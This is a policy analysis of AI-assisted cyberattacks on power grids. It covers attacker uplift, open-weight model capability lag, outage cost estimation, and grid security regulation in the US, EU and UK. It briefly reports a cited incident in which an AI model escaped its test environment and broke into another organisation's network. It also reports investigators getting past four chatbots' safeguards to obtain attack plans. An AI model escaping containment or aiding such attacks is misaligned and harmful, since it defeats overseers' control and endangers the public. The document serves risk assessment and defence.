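| Writing and repairing attack software | A lot | The Monterrey attack, where days or weeks of programming took hours |
| Understanding unfamiliar industrial equipment | Considerably in tests, unclear at real sites | AISI's simulated industrial attack, and Booz Allen's October 2026 laboratory tests with physical industrial equipment |
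| Coordinating attacks on many different sites | Unknown | No published test |
| Reserves, relays and spare equipment | Hardly at all | They work the same way whoever causes the fault |
| Crews who can switch supply back on by hand | Hardly at all | They restored power within hours in Ukraine |
| Fear of retaliation | Slightly, if at all | AI may make attackers harder to identify |
| Lack of motive | Slightly, if at all | A cheaper attack needs less of a reason |

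AI saves attackers time on unfamiliar equipment mostly by reading the manuals for them. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain an industrial device or study its manuals before they could attack it. A model can go through the same manuals in minutes, as Claude did in Monterrey.

Making one stage of an attack much easier may do little for the attack as a whole. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so their chances multiply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a group has a 20 per cent chance of getting through a utility's office network and a 5 per cent chance of then causing an outage, which gives an overall chance of 1 per cent. If AI raises the first figure to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to 4 per cent. That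 is a serious increase, but help with the office network alone cannot raise the overall chance above 5 per cent.

Manual restoration is a weaker safeguard than the Ukrainian cases suggest, for reasons unrelated to AI. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The Ukrainian companies restored power well within 48 hours, but two months later they were still operating without fully restored control systems. A utility that could not operate manually for that long might restore supply and then struggle to keep it stable.

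### Large uplift, or old weaknesses exploited faster?

Booz Allen, which sells AI-based defences, takes the most alarming view, writing that "autonomous offensive cyber has arrived". It cites a July 2026 incident in which an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes Rahul Powar, the head of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift, as saying that AI is lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". He was commenting on the Monterrey attack, which is a weak example because the attacker never got into the operational technology.

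A better argument for large uplift is that much of the attackers' work in 2015 was patient study of three companies' systems, which AI models can do quickly and in many copies at once. This could matter most for the largest attacks. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, finds that no single technical skill is the barrier to causing a catastrophic blackout. The main limit appears to be coordinating many skills across dozens to hundreds of targets. Few human organisations could do that, but teams of AI agents might supply the missing labour. Google has already reported attackers using such teams for other purposes.

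Other specialists think AI mainly helps attackers exploit old weaknesses faster. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told Sabin that AI reduces the time, cost and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace made much the same point, noting that infrastructure companies have struggled for years with exposed equipment and difficult updates. The security writer Adrian Sanabria sees no increase in attacks that use newly discovered flaws, because years-old flaws still work well for opportunistic attackers. But Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can eventually carry out a whole attack.

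These views are closer than they sound. An attacker who can exploit old weaknesses at a hundred utilities in the time that one used to take has gained a great deal, even without a new technique. The views differ mainly on what happens after the break-in. AI will soon be good at operating an unfamiliar control system if that mostly takes reading and persistence, but it will help less if the work depends on local arrangements that nobody wrote down.

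The attacks documented so far fit the "old weaknesses" view better. The AI-generated scripts in the August 2026 advisory relied on publicly known flaws, and nobody has linked AI to a power cut. But the best-documented attacks involved models weaker than the best now available, so they are a less reliable guide to attacks in 2027 than to those in 2026.

### More attempts or worse outages?

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit SaferAI, divide the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the harm per success, which multiply together. If AI doubled the number of attackers and the attempts each one made but didn't change the other two factors, there would be four times as many successful attacks. For electricity, that could mean four times as many short local outages, which is a different problem from one regional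 blackout that lasts a week.

Two of the scenarios concern sabotage of infrastructure, one at small sites and one at large sites. In the model, better AI drew relatively more attackers to large sites, but successful attacks rose less there than at small sites.

This is weak evidence. The infrastructure estimates came from language models simulating experts. The study compared the best AI of late 2025 with a hypothetical system that could reliably complete every task in two hacking benchmarks. The best AI could complete only an eighth of the tasks in one of them. Human experts also assessed a ransomware scenario and expected far larger increases in risk than the language models did, but the study's risk model leaves out most of what defenders might do in response. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

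GovAI estimates that a grid attack causing $100 billion in damage would leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, making it four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any attack on record. That comparison is roughly right. A hundred million people without power for 168 hours is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times the outage from the 2015 attack, which totaled at most 1.35 million customer-hours.

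GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier. If costs scale in proportion to the number of people affected, such an attack would leave about 10 million people without power for a week, still far beyond anything attackers have achieved. NotPetya, potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, also caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. GovAI researcher John Halstead cited that figure in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, written before the 2026 models, and noted that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. He also argued that attacks on critical systems require long autonomous work in unfamiliar surroundings. Models have since done such work in tests, so the low historical losses are now the stronger of his two reasons for calm.

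### States, criminals and political groups

AI adds the least to the skills of the most capable states. GovAI thinks some of them may already be able to cause a $100 billion blackout, and that the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict. AI could still let them prepare attacks at more sites with the same staff. It might also slightly reduce their fear of retaliation by making attackers harder to identify. Murphy and Stone point out that investigators often identify attackers by human habits, such as how they design attack code and which parts they reuse. AI-written code may carry fewer of these traces, as one wiper in the Polish attacks did, though investigators can still follow an attacker's network connections.

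States with moderate skills and a current conflict, such as Iran in 2026, probably gain more from AI. Iran-linked groups have attacked industrial equipment repeatedly, and a war had already removed much of the usual restraint. The time needed to learn specialised equipment may have limited them.

Criminals respond mainly to cost, so AI may make it worth attacking small utilities that were never worth attacking before. To use invented numbers, suppose an attack on a small utility has a 5 per cent chance of earning a $200,000 ransom, or $10,000 on average. The attack would lose money if it took $30,000 worth of skilled labour, but make money if AI cut the cost to $1,000.

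A blackout adds little to a criminal's income, though, and attracts police and intelligence agencies. An older policy memo from the Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility of criminal groups buying more sophisticated capabilities and holding a grid to ransom, but locking a utility's office computers is easier and can earn as much. Criminals are therefore more likely to cause an outage indirectly, for example if staff shut down a plant because they no longer trust its computers.

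Politically motivated groups often want to cause a visible disruption but lack the skill, so they could gain the most from AI relative to their current ability. Cunningham notes that even fairly small infrastructure disruptions are highly visible. A group that wants attention may therefore need only a short outage in one town. No such group without state backing is known to have caused a power cut.

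That does not enable an amateur to cause a catastrophic blackout. GovAI argues that an AI system that could help low-skilled attackers cause one would probably create more serious dangers in other fields first.

### Who gets the capable models, and when?

The developer of a commercial model can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use and ban customers. It can also limit who gets the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, according to *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

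These measures slow attackers down but don't reliably stop them. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that US government investigators got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots and obtained plans for physical attacks. However, the investigators tried only one scenario on each chatbot, and OpenAI and Google said their models were older versions. A developer that catches an attacker can at least cut off access, as Anthropic did after the Mexican attacks.

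Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards and run it where its developer cannot see, and the developer cannot undo the release. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

How long safeguards and restricted release can protect utilities therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

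| Measured by | Date | Ability compared | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind closed ones through most of 2025, so the lag had narrowed by the summer. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a later estimate, which may mean that closed models pulled ahead again, or only that the tests differed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag, but it measured general ability, which is a less reliable guide to hacking skill. Six months is a reasonable working figure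 for utilities.

In May 2026 AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's simulated industrial attack. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six or seven months, one of similar ability would appear around the end of 2026, and one that matched GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the Zero Energy range, would appear around the middle of 2027. The actual dates could easily be later. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

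The price of using AI models will not deter attackers. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $1.19 but got less far.

### Does AI help defenders as much?

Defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Researchers had logged 100,222 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. AI-assisted searching accounts for most of them, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, quoted by Lichtenberg. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Transformer that this favours defenders in the long run, because defenders fix the flaws they find, but he called the period before then "kind of scary".

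A model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which Murphy and Stone discuss, helps explain why the order matters. When both sides put little effort into finding flaws, extra effort helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. At high levels of effort, it helps the defender, because a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and a thorough search can find nearly all of them. AI could bring well-run software companies to that higher level of effort.

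Security fixes protect a utility only once they are installed, which is slow on industrial equipment and impossible on some old devices. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an open-weight model could turn a web browser's published fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If the same holds for industrial software, a utility that takes a year to install a fix gives attackers that long to exploit the flaw.

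*Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article that the manufacturer Siemens Energy contributed to POWER Magazine, contrasts the 15 minutes AI can take to exploit a flaw with the months utilities take to recover. The two figures measure different things, since exploiting one flaw is only part of an attack. It is fairer to compare the time needed to exploit a flaw with the time utilities take to install a fix, and attackers are faster on that measure too.

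Utilities cannot simply rush to install security fixes, because an inadequately tested fix could cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. In November 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked an outage on a classified National Security Agency network to the installation of security fixes. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, a company that tests clients' defences, said that emergency fixes often go into core systems without full testing. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) interprets the strain on security teams that autumn as a sign that the system was working, but expects the surge of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

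AI therefore helps software makers more quickly than it helps the owners of old industrial equipment. For the next few years, many utilities may protect themselves better by keeping attackers away from vulnerable devices than by fixing the devices.

### What would show that the uplift is larger?

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) discusses how to set limits on risk before harm occurs at scale. For grids, that means watching for changes that come before a major blackout. A rise in AI-written attack code would not be enough to show that AI has removed the obstacles to grid attacks, and neither would more scanning of industrial equipment, which shows only that attackers are trying.

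The clearest sign that AI had removed these obstacles would be a power cut caused by a group with no industrial experience or state backing, with logs or recovered prompts showing that a model had operated the control system. The Monterrey attacker came nearest to this but failed. A second sign would be simultaneous disruption at many sites with different equipment. The 30 or more Polish sites do not count because they had similar set-ups. Success across dissimilar sites would suggest that AI had supplied the coordination that GovAI considers the main limit.

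Investigators could also track how long attackers take to disrupt supply after entering a network. The group behind the October 2022 blackout took about four months. If newcomers began doing this in days, without buying access or expertise from a specialist group, AI would be the most likely explanation. An increase in attacks using newly discovered flaws in industrial equipment would count against Sanabria's view that old flaws are enough.

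If open-weight models reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview around the end of 2026, almost anyone will be able to use that level of skill without safeguards. If break-ins then rise sharply over the next year or two but power cuts don't, that would be evidence that a lack of expertise was never the main reason attacks rarely cut power.

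## Which attacks should planners prepare for, and how is the harm measured?

Planners have to prepare for attacks of very different sizes, because AI makes small disruptions more likely but does not yet make a long blackout much easier to cause. The crews and spare equipment they need depend on how many customers lose power, for how long, and whether the grid's equipment survives, so they do not need to guess the method of attack.

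| Scenario | Closest real event | Upper limit on service lost in that event |
|---|---|---|
| Many small sites disrupted at once | At least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | None |
| One utility's customers without power for hours or days | Three Ukrainian companies, December 2015 | 1.35 million customer-hours |
| Several regions without power for weeks, with damaged equipment | No cyberattack; for scale, the Texas winter blackouts of 2021 | 1.3 billion customer-hours |
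| Cyberattack combined with physical attack in war | One Ukrainian operator, October 2022 | No public figure |

### How plausible is each scenario?

The Polish attack shows that one group can disrupt dozens of small sites in a day. Customers noticed nothing because the farms kept generating. A similar attack could cause a blackout only if the sites stopped generating at the same time and the grid was short of reserves or already strained, as Spain's was in April 2025.

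Sites that look separate can fail together. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's summary of federal security audits, reports that affiliates and vendors held combined control of generation. A planner who treats every small plant as a separate risk will underestimate how much generation a grid could lose at once. AI has probably made this scenario more likely than the other three, because it lets attackers exploit old weaknesses in many places without hiring more people.

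The second scenario has already happened, at least for a few hours. No confirmed cyberattack has cut off a utility's customers for days, but an arson attack in Berlin on 3 January 2026 caused a five-day blackout that affected 45,000 households, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare*. That is at most 5.4 million customer-hours, four times the upper limit for the 2015 cyberattack. A cyberattack could cause an outage that long only if something stopped crews from restoring supply by hand, such as equipment damaged in the attack or too few trained people for the number of sites.

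No cyberattack has come close to the third scenario. Attackers would have to get past the protections on large equipment at many sites, and the owners would have to run short of spares. The 2016 attackers in Ukraine failed to get past those protections at a single site.

Storms do cause outages on this scale. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, a study of how to model such losses, lists about 2.7 million households and 12 days for Hurricane Ian in 2022, and 4 million households and 14 days for Texas in 2021. The table's figure of 1.3 billion customer-hours for Texas comes from multiplying households by days, and it is far too high because most households got their power back much sooner. These events are good evidence of what a long blackout does to people, but they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could cause one.

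In war, missiles can do the lasting damage that cyberattacks have not done, so the fourth scenario is more plausible than the third for any country within reach of an enemy's weapons. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* reports that strikes on Ukraine's energy system had tripled compared with earlier years of the war and nearly collapsed the grid. Cyberattacks have contributed little so far, but they would matter more if they cut off communications or control while crews were repairing bomb damage. CSIS thinks Iran has no long-range weapons that could damage energy infrastructure inside the United States, though its supporters there could use drones.

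For most utilities outside a war zone, the second scenario is the best basis for everyday planning. It has a precedent, and the crews and manual procedures it requires are also useful after a storm. The third works better as a stress test to find out which supplies and agreements would run out first.

### The Lloyd's blackout

The best-known published version of the third scenario is *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In it, a cyberattack in July damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC. About half the affected area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. The study also includes two other versions, both more severe.

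| | Mildest version | Middle version | Extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged generators | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90 per cent have power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average time without power across the region | 3.8 days | 8.1 days | 13.8 days |
| Direct losses | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Lost US economic output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |

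Lloyd's calls the scenario "improbable" and says it is not a prediction. It notes that attackers cannot scale up cyberattacks indefinitely, because they need expertise and resources and must get past each victim's defences. Even so, it places the event within the one-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to survive. The study includes no public calculation that outsiders could use to check that probability, and no attack since has come near the scenario.

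The length of the blackout is also open to question. The region had 676 generators of more than 100 megawatts, so the 50 lost in the scenario are about 7 per cent of them. Losing that many at once could well cause a cascade, but the other 93 per cent should be able to supply most customers once operators have restarted the grid. In the scenario, some areas stay dark mainly because companies refuse to reconnect until they understand what destroyed the generators. That reaction is believable, and it means that a quick, trustworthy investigation could shorten such a blackout as much as new generators could.

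The cost depends heavily on the economic assumptions. The researchers assume that an area without power exports nothing and that its consumption and labour productivity fall by half. They also assume that market confidence drops by 5, 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the version. An economic model gives a total of $243 billion for the mildest version under these assumptions. The $61 billion of direct losses is a separate estimate, which prices the undelivered electricity sector by sector.

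A later study, *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences*, gives a much lower figure for a blackout of similar length. Sue Wing, Larsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed customers of Commonwealth Edison, which serves the Chicago area, and used their answers to calibrate a regional economic model. They found that 14 days without power would cost the area 10.4 per cent of three months' output. The region in the Lloyd's scenario produces 32 per cent of US output, so the same percentage loss there would be roughly $150 billion at 2015 output levels. That is about a seventh of the Lloyd's total for the extreme version, in which the average customer also goes about 14 days without power.

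Much of the gap comes from what each study counts, so a blackout's estimated cost is hard to interpret without the assumptions behind it. Lloyd's counts lost output over five years, including the effect of weaker market confidence, while the Chicago estimate covers three months. Other studies count even less. *Stochastic Counterfactual Risk Analysis for the Vulnerability Assessment of Cyber‐Physical Attacks*, for example, models attacks on British distribution networks. It uses the same forecasting company's economic model as Lloyd's but feeds in only the household spending lost in 24 hours.

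The 2003 Northeast blackout offers a rough check on the Lloyd's scenario. The US Department of Energy estimated American losses at $4–10 billion, according to *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022). The blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, more than half as many as in the Lloyd's scenario, but most had power again within two days. This suggests that most of the loss in the Lloyd's scenario comes from how long the outage lasts.

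Even if the Lloyd's figures are right, the average yearly cost is modest. A one-in-200 annual chance of losing $243 billion averages $1.2 billion a year. Lloyd's cites an estimate of $96 billion a year for ordinary American power interruptions, with a plausible range of $36–156 billion. Two-thirds of that cost comes from interruptions of five minutes or less. The case for preparing for an extreme blackout therefore depends more on harm that money cannot easily repair than on average cost.

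### What GridEx tests

NERC's E-ISAC holds GridEx every two years, a North American exercise in which utilities rehearse their response to a combined cyber and physical attack. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). Executives held a discussion exercise the next day.

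The attacker in GridEx was a fictional hostile state called Crimsonia. *Controlled chaos*, an account by Minnkota, a power cooperative that took part, describes simulated intrusions, malware outbreaks, supply disruptions, misinformation and attackers with chainsaws. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) adds drones, military threats and a sporting event. GridEx is therefore closest to the fourth scenario, but set in North America.

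The most concrete finding in the coverage concerned drones. Participants told NERC that government agencies gave them varying guidance on which detection equipment they could legally use. NERC's Kimberly Mielcarek told Utility Dive that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to work with industry to identify equipment that utilities may legally use, and to clarify what help is available. A finding from GridEx VI, four years earlier, matters more for cyberattacks. Participants agreed then that losing communications "would essentially halt the grid restoration process", Utility Dive reported.

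GridEx is useful for finding gaps like these, but it does not estimate risk. The organisers choose events that will strain the participants, so the scenario does not show which events are likely. According to the American Public Power Association, the public report that NERC released in March 2026 covers the scenario, participation and recommendations. Planners cannot learn from these how many customers would have lost power or for how long. Small utilities with few staff may also find it hardest to spare people for the two-day exercise, even though they could be among the easiest to attack.

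GridEx runs every two years, which is slow compared with progress in AI. GridEx VIII took place six months before a model first completed AISI's simulated industrial attack, and GridEx IX is not due until 2027.

### Putting a number on an outage

A count of customer-hours lost has to account for gradual restoration. If 100,000 customers are all without power for 24 hours, they lose 2.4 million customer-hours. If crews reconnect them at a steady rate over the same day, the average customer waits 12 hours and the total is 1.2 million. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) describes the measure as the area under a curve of customers without power over time. Multiplying the total by an average cost per customer-hour gives a simple estimate of what the event cost customers. The utility's own costs, such as repairs, are additional.

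Planners more often price the electricity itself. The value of lost load is the estimated cost to customers of each unit of electricity not supplied. An illustrative example shows how it works:

- 100,000 customers use an average of 1.2 kilowatts each, about as much as an American home.
- They are all without power for 24 hours, so the utility fails to supply 100,000 × 1.2 × 24 = 2.88 million kilowatt-hours.
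- At $10 per kilowatt-hour, the loss is $28.8 million.

If the utility restores everyone in 12 hours, the loss per outage halves to $14.4 million, however often such attacks happen. Their frequency does affect how much it is worth spending on faster restoration. Restoring power in 12 hours would save an average of $288,000 a year if an outage like this happened once in 50 years, and $2.88 million a year if it happened once in five. Nobody knows how often AI-assisted attacks will cut off power, but utilities know roughly how often storms do, and faster restoration reduces the losses from both.

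The $10 figure is much less certain than the arithmetic. The best recent public figures come from Texas, where the grid operator, ERCOT, commissioned the consulting firm Brattle to survey homes and businesses. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) put the average loss for a one-hour outage at $35,685 per megawatt-hour, or about $36 per kilowatt-hour. The state's regulator then set $35,000 per megawatt-hour as the official value for reliability planning, according to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024). At that value, the loss in the example would be about $101 million.

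But if all 100,000 customers were homes, the loss would be only about $3 million. Texan households put the value at $1.09 per kilowatt-hour for a 16-hour outage, the longest in the survey. Small businesses raise the average a great deal because they use little electricity, so even a moderate loss per outage is huge per kilowatt-hour. The household figures also come from the few invited customers who completed the survey, 3 per cent in the areas with competing electricity retailers.

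The same uncertainty affects decisions about particular investments. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) estimates that positioning repair crews before a storm breaks even at a cost of $1,546 per county per day under the study's central assumptions, but at $15,457 if lost electricity is worth $5 per kilowatt-hour and the crews halve restoration time. A utility should therefore test its plans against a range of values, because the case for an investment is weak if it makes sense only at the highest one.

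### Why long outages need their own estimates

The Texas survey shows that the cost of an hour without power varies even within a single day, but the worked example assumes that every hour costs the same.

| Length of outage | Average value per kilowatt-hour | Total cost per kilowatt of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $35.69 | $36 |
| 2 hours | $21.33 | $43 |
| 4 hours | $13.34 | $53 |
| 8 hours | $10.44 | $83 |
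| 16 hours | $13.58 | $217 |

Much of an outage's cost comes at the start, when machines stop and staff can't work, so a second hour adds little. The cost climbs again later; losses of temperature-sensitive goods, for example, increase after four to eight hours, according to RMI's *Power outages cost more than we account for*. On these figures, cutting an outage from two hours to one saves 16 per cent of the cost, while cutting it from 16 hours to eight saves 62 per cent. Faster restoration is therefore worth more in a long outage than the simple example suggests.

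A planner who used the eight-hour value for a 16-hour outage would underestimate the cost by almost a quarter, while the one-hour value would overstate it. Neither is reliable for outages of several days, because these values mostly describe local interruptions. A family whose street has no power can eat in a restaurant across town, and a factory can get parts from a supplier that is still working. In a regional blackout those alternatives disappear. Backup batteries and fuel also run out, and people start paying for generators or leaving home. Studies of direct costs have typically left out this spending, according to the USC Price School, whose researchers worked on the Chicago study.

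US researchers now use separate tools to estimate losses from short and long outages. The calculator that utilities use for local interruptions of up to 24 hours was updated in February 2026 with surveys covering 30 service territories, according to Berkeley Lab's *ICE Calculator 2* (2026). The model from the Chicago study covers widespread outages of one to 14 days. Berkeley Lab reports that this model estimates losses to the Chicago area's economy of $1.8 billion for a one-day outage, $3.7 billion for three days and $15.2 billion for 14 days.

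These results complicate the common claim that each extra day of a blackout costs more than the last. The first day is the most expensive, the second and third cost about $0.95 billion each, and the remaining 11 average $1.05 billion a day. Lloyd's argues that indirect losses accelerate as an outage goes on, but in the Chicago figures daily costs rise only slightly after the third day. A stronger reason to think that standard values understate the harm from long blackouts is that they leave out harm that barely affects economic output.

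In the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario, for example, sewage spills contaminate the water supply of 2 million people, and a chemical leak into drinking water makes another 10,000 ill. Yet water supply and waste management account for only $70 million of the $61 billion in direct losses, or about 0.1 per cent. The figure is small because that sector is a small part of the economy, and it doesn't measure how long people can manage without safe water.

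Monetary estimates also leave out deaths, which rise in long outages, for a similar reason. Household values come from asking people what they would pay to avoid an outage, and their answers depend partly on what they can afford. Someone who relies on a breathing machine may have no more to spend than a neighbour who would only miss a television programme. Planners therefore need to count deaths above the normal level, and how many people lack safe water and for how many days, separately from the monetary estimates.

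These counts can change which repairs come first. A pumping station counts as one customer when outages are measured in customer-hours, even if it supplies drinking water to 50,000 people. A utility that tried only to reduce customer-hours would reconnect a street of 40 houses before the pumping station.

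## How well are grids defended now?

Grid defences are strongest at the control centres and high-voltage sites whose loss would do the most damage. They are weaker at small power stations, wind and solar farms and local distribution networks, where much of the confirmed disruption since 2015 has happened. A good part of this difference comes from the law, because regulators started with the sites that mattered most to the wider grid, and many of their rules for the others are very new or not yet in force.

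### Who must protect what in the United States?

American companies that own or run parts of the high-voltage grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which NERC writes and FERC approves. FERC approved the first eight in January 2008. A major revision in 2013 sorted computer systems into high, medium and low impact, according to the harm an attacker could do to the grid by compromising them. For example, a control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnection is at least medium impact. Most systems are low impact and face fewer requirements.

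FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains that the federal standards generally cover equipment that operates at 100,000 volts or more, and that federal law excludes local distribution. State regulators, city councils or the boards of customer-owned cooperatives oversee local networks instead, and their requirements vary. This gap is large because someone who copied the 2015 attack on Ukrainian distribution companies could black out customers in the United States largely through equipment that the federal standards don't cover.

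Since 1 April 2026, FERC has required companies to be able to cut off suppliers' remote access to low-impact sites and detect malicious traffic that arrives through it. Utility Dive reported that FERC gave companies three years to comply because there are so many low-impact systems and high demand could delay the equipment.

A stricter version, CIP-003-11, will require companies to authenticate every remote user, protect login details in transit and look for malicious traffic from any outside source. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) says the aim is to prevent a coordinated attack on many small sites, which could do far more harm than an attack on any one of them. The approval took effect on 26 May 2026, but companies have a transition period before they must comply.

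Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the new standard requires companies to detect intruders but not to respond within a set time. FERC acknowledged that the standard has no explicit response requirement unless an intruder disrupts a system. It declined to add one, partly because companies must already have incident response plans and NERC is working on better guidance. The objection still applies to pre-positioning, because it disrupts nothing at first.

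The other big change is the introduction of standards for monitoring inside control networks. Older standards focused on the network's boundary, which does little against an intruder who has already crossed it with a stolen password, as Volt Typhoon often did. FERC's approval of the first monitoring standard, CIP-015-1, took effect on 2 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). FERC approved an expanded version on 10 August 2026. The timetable given in Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) applies only to high- and medium-impact systems with outside network connections.

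| Deadline | What companies must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Control systems at control centres and their backups |
| 1 October 2029 | The systems that manage electronic and physical access at those centres |
| 1 October 2030 | Control systems at other medium-impact sites, such as substations and power stations |
| 1 October 2031 | The systems that manage access at those other sites |

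Starting with control centres makes sense, since an intruder there could affect the most customers. The remaining sites are also scattered, and companies may have to schedule outages to install the monitoring equipment. But the last deadline falls six years after the first approval. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so attackers will probably have much better tools well before all the monitoring is in place.

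### What do Europe and Britain require?

The European Union's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers medium-sized and large companies in energy and many other sectors. Unlike the American standards, it includes electricity distribution. Companies must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and the most important ones risk fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a directive takes full effect in a country only once that country writes it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 17 October 2024, and the following month the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing it.

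A separate EU regulation, the network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows, has been in force since 13 June 2024. It sets requirements according to how badly an attack on a company could disrupt electricity flows between countries, which is a better guide to the danger than the company's number of employees. Companies above one threshold must meet minimum controls, and those above a higher threshold must also meet advanced controls. Authorities must assess the risks in three-year cycles, and many of the companies' duties begin only as the first cycle proceeds.

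Britain still relies on its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover electricity generators only if they have at least 2,000 megawatts of capacity. The plant that hackers shut down in July 2026 had about 15 megawatts, so the regulations would not have covered it unless its owner had many other plants.

On 12 November 2025, the UK government introduced a bill to amend these regulations, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). As of 5 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December.

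The bill would require a first report of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Companies would also have to report significant intrusions that had not yet interrupted a service. That would make officials more likely to learn about pre-positioning before an attacker used it.

It would also regulate two kinds of business that matter to the grid. One is large load controllers, companies that manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances. The criminals who claimed they could control customers' car chargers would have been interfering with these flows. The other is managed service providers, outside firms that run other organisations' computers. A minister said in a debate reported by Westminster Brief that these firms have "deep access into their customers' systems".

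In October the UK government proposed an amendment that would help it find out how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government plans to phase in the cyber bill's duties and consult on technical thresholds. Compliance Hub (2026), a compliance website, expects the bill to have little practical effect before about 2028.

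### What do audits and surveys find?

The best official evidence comes from FERC's audits, in which staff interview employees, inspect sites and check documents. In the year to September 2025, staff found that most of the practices they examined met the mandatory requirements, but they also found possible violations and security risks. FERC audited several companies and did not name them, so the results cannot show what share of the industry complies.

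One recurring mistake was that some companies left out small generators when they added up how much generation a control centre ran. Auditors had found companies running more than 500 small generators in one interconnection, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 1,700 megawatts. That is not far below the 2,000 megawatts whose loss set off the Spanish blackout. A company that omits such generators may rate a medium-impact control centre as low impact and skip the protections it needs.

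NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) is less reassuring about the industry as a whole, finding persistent gaps in basic work such as keeping an accurate list of equipment, controlling changes to settings and installing security fixes. NERC thinks much of the remaining risk comes from companies not knowing where they still use outdated technology. That would also make advanced monitoring harder to interpret, because an analyst who doesn't know what equipment should be on a network can't easily tell which traffic is suspicious.

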